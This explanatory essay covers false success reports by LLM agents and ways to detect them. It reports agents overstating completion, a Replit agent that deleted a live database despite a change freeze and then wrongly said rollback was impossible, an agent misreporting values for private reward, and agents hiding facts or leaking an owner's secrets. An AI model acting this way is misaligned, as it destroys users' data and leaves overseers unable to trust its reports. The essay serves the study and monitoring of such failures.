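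This theory covers only crashes. It assumes that a process either follows its program or stops for good, so any running process is doing its job. This isn't true of LLM agents. The heartbeat usually comes from the program that runs the agent, which can send one every second regardless of what the model writes. Ash and Flux, the two agents that talked to each other for nine days, would have passed a heartbeat check the whole time.

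*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes a coding agent that made the same mistake. It pushed a fix for a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but it had checked the previous version, which was still running. The new build had not started.

For a detector of false reports, completeness would mean catching every false report, and accuracy would mean not flagging true ones. Waiting helps distinguish a slow process from a dead one, because the slow one eventually sends another heartbeat, but a false report looks the same as a true one however long the recipient waits.

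### How often agents wrongly report success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents that had failed a task claimed to have completed it, using runs from two benchmarks. In tau2-bench, agents serve simulated customers, and a program compares the final state of the database with the correct one. In AppWorld, agents use simulated apps, such as email and shopping, and can write "success" or "fail" into a status field at the end.

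| Setting | Failed runs | Share with a claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 393 | 45% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 895 | 47% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld, agents that assess their own work | 1,879 | 75.8% |

These percentages are shares of the failures. Most tau2-bench runs succeeded, so false claims of success occurred in about 6% of all 9,876 runs. The AppWorld figure of 75.8% comes from older models such as GPT-4o. It excludes 3,120 runs in which the agent wrote no status, as well as two agent designs that always write "success", so it applies only to agents that explicitly signal whether they are done.

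Models differed widely in how often they claimed success after failing. On tau2-bench, GPT-5.2 did so in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but in these runs it used the reasoning to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

The telecom result is the most interesting for collectives because the simulated customer in those tasks can check the outcome independently, whereas in the other two sets of tasks only the agent has access to the system. Advani suggests that a second party who can check may discourage false claims, but warns that this is one set of tasks with only 15 false successes. Telecom tasks may also differ in other ways.

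Yang and colleagues compared 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, with the logs of what the agents had done. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the log supported, and 100 contained two or more such claims. To find out what goes wrong, they separately analysed 339 claims that the agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them.

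| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after the agent pushed its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | "All clean", based on a line showing only that a check had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Blaming one audio component for a silent app without testing it separately |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The health check that described the old version |

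Some claims belong to more than one category. The shares may also be skewed towards easily noticed mistakes, because a user had to spot each one. In most of these cases the agent had done real work. The agent that pushed to the wrong repository, for example, had merged the changes correctly, and all 225 tests it ran had passed.

If an orchestrator receives five reports like these, and false claims occur independently, the chance that at least one report contains a false claim is 1 − 0.628⁵, or about 90%. Many of the claims would be harmless, but the orchestrator cannot tell which. When a developer objected, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the developer. An orchestrator that never objects avoids this work but builds on the false claim.

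### The Replit database

The best-known false report by an agent concerned a deleted database. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, from SaaStr, the community for people in the software business that Lemkin runs, gives a first-hand account. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The app's test and live versions shared one database, so nothing stopped the agent from reaching the live data.

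When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had run commands without permission and "panicked" when its queries came back empty. It added, "I destroyed months of work in seconds," according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025).

The agent also falsely claimed that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a 19 July post quoted by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out that Replit's introductory guide said a rollback also reverses changes to the database.

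SaaStr's account describes this as an attempt to conceal the deletion, though it puts the word "lied" in quotation marks. The evidence for concealment is weak, because the same account notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and so may simply have made up a plausible answer. The confession is not good evidence of a motive either. A language model asked to explain its behaviour will produce an explanation whether or not it is the real one, and the confession's mention of "months of work" does not fit a project that was nine days old.

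Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" (SFist, *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up*, 2025). The company then separated test databases from live ones, made restoring easier and gave the agent access to the documentation. The separation would have prevented this deletion whatever the agent did or reported. SaaStr noted that there was still no way to enforce a freeze.

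Only one agent was involved, and its report went to a person who had lost data and had good reason to doubt it. In a collective, the report might go to another agent whose task is to get the app running again. If that agent believes no backup exists, it may start rebuilding the data by hand and overwrite what a rollback would have restored.

Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded a milder case. A group of agents had to report who won the 2026 football World Cup, and only one had internet access. Its built-in tool for fetching web pages rejected two requests, so it told the others it could not look anything up. It never tried the command line, which would have worked, and the group failed. In another run, an agent with the same access used the command line to find the result before the task ended. A false claim that something is impossible can persist for a long time because it gives everyone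 a reason not to try.

### Misreporting for a reward

The Replit agent had no obvious reason to give a false report. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent did have a reason. Two agents steer drones over a grid whose cells are worth 2, 1, 0 or −1 points. In each round, a coordinator names four cells. Agent 1 knows their values, but Agent 2 knows only what Agent 1 reports. Agent 2 chooses a cell first, and Agent 1 then takes one of the others. Both are told to maximise the team's score first and their own second.

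Over eight runs of four rounds each, Agent 1 reported 128 values, and 72 of them were false. False reports occurred in every run. The table shows the first round of one run.

| Cell | True value | Reported value | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 2 | 0 | Agent 1 |
| (0,2) | 1 | 2 | Agent 2 |
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | Nobody |
| (0,1) | −1 | −1 | Nobody |

The team earned three points, the highest total possible. With true reports, Agent 2 would presumably have taken the two-point cell and left Agent 1 the one-point cell, for the same total. The false report only moved a point from one agent to the other, so a developer watching the team's score would have seen nothing wrong.

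It also means that Agent 1 was pursuing its goals in the order it had been given them. The experiment shows that an agent may misreport when misreporting serves its goals, but it doesn't show that agents misreport without a reason. Huang and colleagues did not run a version without the private incentive, so it is unclear how many of the 72 false values were strategic. Some look more like mistakes. In the last round of the same run, for example, Agent 1 reported a hazard as worth one point, which would have hurt the team if Agent 2 had chosen that cell.

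Classical theory's remedy for this set-up is a signature. The coordinator sent Agent 1 the true values along with the list of cells. If the coordinator had signed the values with authenticators like those Pease and colleagues describe, Agent 2 could have detected every change. A signature would not help if Agent 1 had discovered the values itself, because Agent 1 would then be signing its own claims.

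### Agents with different owners

Strategic reports are most likely when agents work for different people. The largest study of such groups so far, which Shekkizhar and colleagues published in October 2026, covers 488 scenarios in more than 2,500 runs. They call their list of failures in agent-to-agent systems A²-Failures. Each agent had its own isolated computer environment with private documents, passwords and tools, and could reach the others only by sending messages.

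| Owners' interests | Fields | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Legal work, customer records, risk management, data requests in a growing team | 374 |
| Partly shared | Software releases, security incidents | 56 |
| Opposed | Shopping, auctions, contract negotiation | 58 |

A program and several analysis agents marked notable events in the logs. The researchers then read the runs, grouped the problems and checked the important ones against what had happened in each agent's environment. They identified 20 failure modes in four categories.

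| Category | Modes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and delegation | 5 | Never contacting an agent that holds a necessary document; dropping a price limit when passing on a task |
| Grounding and consistency | 5 | Submitting the result before a reply arrives; two parties filing different versions of one agreement |
| Verification | 4 | Accepting another agent's claim without checking it |
| Conduct and fidelity | 6 | Claiming an approval that does not exist; revealing the owner's secrets to the other side |

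Agents often failed to contact one another, even though every agent could look up who else was available. The lead agent's decision to write to the others depended mostly on whether the task description mentioned what they had.

The four verification modes are:

- *No re-check*: the agent never returns to a source to test what another agent has claimed.
- *Filing on unchecked corroboration*: it treats another agent's description of evidence as the evidence itself.
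- *Detection without consequence*: it notices a contradiction but acts as if it had not.
- *Undrawn conclusion*: it has all the facts that reveal a contradiction but does not put them together.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent re-fetched a document or re-queried a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents did sometimes repeat calculations, as when a buyer's agent worked through the figures in a contract before filing it. In one of the World Cup runs, the coordinator filed a correct answer with the remark "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions", although it had not looked at any of the four and was relying on the other agents' reports.

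The set-up may explain part of this finding. Agents could not see into one another's environments, so in many cases the recipient had no source to check the claim against. The automatic marking may also have missed a few checks. The study documents which failures happen but does not estimate their rates, so we do not know in what share of runs a check was possible and would have changed the result.

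Some agents failed to use evidence they already had. In one scenario, a buyer's agent needed eight tents by a certain date. The merchant's agent claimed that only two were left and that more would take 18 days, though 40 were in stock. The buyer's agent found a public shipping list that contradicted this and replied, "That does not add up." When the merchant's agent refused to give stock figures, the buyer's agent gave up and recorded that no purchase was possible, although it could have bought all eight.

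As in the drone experiment, the final result can hide such problems. In a dispute over a service outage, the two sides filed matching settlements of $24,000, which passed all ten checks of the outcome. But the vendor's agent had told the client confidential details about the cause of the outage. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore recommend judging each agent separately, by how well it served its own owner.

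### Error or strategy

A false report may be a mistake or a deliberate deception, and the recipient usually can't tell which. The agent that denied having internet access was wrong about its own abilities. In some of the security scenarios, an agent had private instructions to hide which computer had been attacked, and it filed the wrong answer even after receiving proof of the right one. Both agents sent well-formed, confident messages, and it is possible to tell the two cases apart only from the logs of their environments.

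Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, count a completion report as unfaithful if the record of the run does not support it, whatever the reason, so they don't have to judge the agent's intent. This definition is sensible for someone who only has to decide whether to rely on a report. By this standard, an agent is faithful if it fails and reports the failure, or if it uses a substitute source and mentions it.

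The cause still matters for prevention. A developer may be able to remove the cause of a mistake, such as the missing documentation at Replit. Spot checks also give a fair estimate of how often mistakes occur, because a mistake does not depend on whether anyone will check. But a strategic agent may adapt to the checks. If a program verifies that an invoice exists but not what it contains, the agent has an incentive to file a real invoice with false contents.

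Changing the incentive may then work better than looking for lies. In some of the auctions Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, bidders had instructions to deceive. The item went to the highest bid that a bidder's owner had authorised, whatever the agents told one another, so the deception gained them nothing. The simplest step for a developer who controls the agents' goals is to avoid rewarding one agent at another's expense. A researcher can test whether false reports are strategic by removing the reward, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether they stop.

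### What the Byzantine model assumes

Distributed-systems theory already covers false reports. An agent that claims to have filed a document it never wrote has a Byzantine fault by definition, whether it is mistaken or lying. But the theory's protections depend on two assumptions that these groups of agents violate.

Byzantine fault tolerance assumes that only a limited minority of components are faulty. It needs at least 3f+1 components to tolerate f faulty ones, so tolerating one liar takes four agents, and a negotiation has only two. Among the coding agents, 37% of reports contained a false or unsupported claim, but no fixed set of faulty agents produced them.

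The other assumption is that correct components follow a protocol that requires checking. In Pease and colleagues' procedure, every honest processor passes on what it heard and compares the reports it receives, whether or not it suspects anything. LLM agents check only if they decide to, and in Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs they did not. An honest agent that repeats a false claim also helps the liar spread it. Suppose agent A falsely tells B that a contract has lapsed, and B passes this on to C. If D then hears it from both B and C, the claim appears to have two independent sources, but both reports come from A.

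A perfect Byzantine protocol guarantees that all honest processors record the same value for a faulty processor, but that value may be false because no other processor can read its clock. Similarly, if an agent says "I don't have the expert report", the other agents can make sure they all heard the same answer, but they cannot find out by voting whether it is true.

Processors in distributed systems can also lie, but more of an agent collective's work depends on claims about private matters, and otherwise competent agents accept those claims without checking them. However, agents' reports are often easier to check than those of processors with private clocks, because most of the work agents report leaves traces that another program can inspect, such as a database row, a file or a running program.

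### Checking the state instead of the report

In the weakest kind of check, a language model reads only what the agent wrote and did, then judges whether the run looks successful. Advani tested five models as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on runs from tau2-bench. The best judge had an AUROC of 0.64, meaning a 64% chance of rating a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Giving the judges the full task description did not help. They tended to believe runs that ended with a confident message, which is how false successes end.

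A simple program that had learned which words tend to occur in false successes had an AUROC of 0.83. Advani also reports that it caught 72% of false successes when it flagged 10% of the runs, compared with 13% for the best judge. That comparison is unfair to the judge, because the published precision figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the program's test were false successes, compared with about 45% in the judge's test. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of the runs can catch only about 22% of the false successes. The AUROC does not depend on the share of false successes, so the program's advantage is real but smaller than the 72% suggests. About half of the runs the program flagged were not false successes.

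Newer models do better when they compare a report with the log of the agent's actions. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the logs from SWE-chat and asked it to find unfaithful claims in the reports. It found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they also gave it their own categories of discrepancies to look for, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same team devised the categories and labelled the reports, so the method may work less well on other data.

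A log shows what an agent did, but not always what resulted. The log of the "healthy" service contained a real health check that passed. The result listed an older version, so a careful reader could have seen that it did not cover the fix. Only later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not started. An agent's owner may also refuse to share its log with the other side.

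Xu and colleagues instead trained a small classifier to recognise, from the model's internal activity, when an agent is likely to claim a success it has not achieved. When the risk is high, the software prompts the agent to review its history before continuing. This reduced false completion reports by an average of 40.6% across three small open models. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it cannot check an agent that belongs to somebody else.

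| What the check reads | Would it reveal that the new version is not running? | Could it check another owner's agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The report | No | Yes |
| The log of the agent's actions | No, but it shows that the health check covered an older version | Only if the owner shares the log |
| The model's internal activity | Perhaps, as a warning without details | No |
| The server itself | Yes | Only with access to the server |

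Reading the state directly is the most reliable of these methods and often takes the least work. If an agent reports that it added a comment to a ticket, a program can look for the comment, as in reconciliation after a lost reply. The orchestrator then relies on the comment itself, rather than the agent's report, to mark the task as finished. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs, the only checks came from rules built into the task. In one run, a program compared two results, found that they differed by up to 13.76, and rejected them.

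Such a program has to check the right thing, which the health check did not, and it has to use evidence the agent cannot falsify. If an agent writes both the code and the file of test results, the file is just another report, so the program should run the tests itself. As with checks for missing evidence, somebody has to specify in advance what to look for, which is easy for a ticket and hard for a legal memo. Yang and colleagues suggest concentrating on the claims that determine what people accept, merge or deploy.

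When agents have different owners, neither side is likely to open its database to the other, but they can often rely on a third party's records. In one scenario, an escrow service's agent had to decide who should get $428 for a parcel that had gone to the wrong address. The seller's agent falsely claimed that the postcode on the label matched the order, and the escrow agent believed the claim and withheld the buyer's refund. The delivery company knew the correct postcode. If the rules had required a delivery record signed by that company, the seller's agent could not have changed it, and the escrow agent would not have had to decide whom to trust.

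State checks are least useful for claims that something cannot be done. The database did not show that Replit's rollback would work, and the agent's statement that it was impossible matched everything the agent had seen. The only way to test the claim was to try the rollback. A developer can make such a test safe by requiring agents to attempt recovery on a copy of the data before they report a loss.
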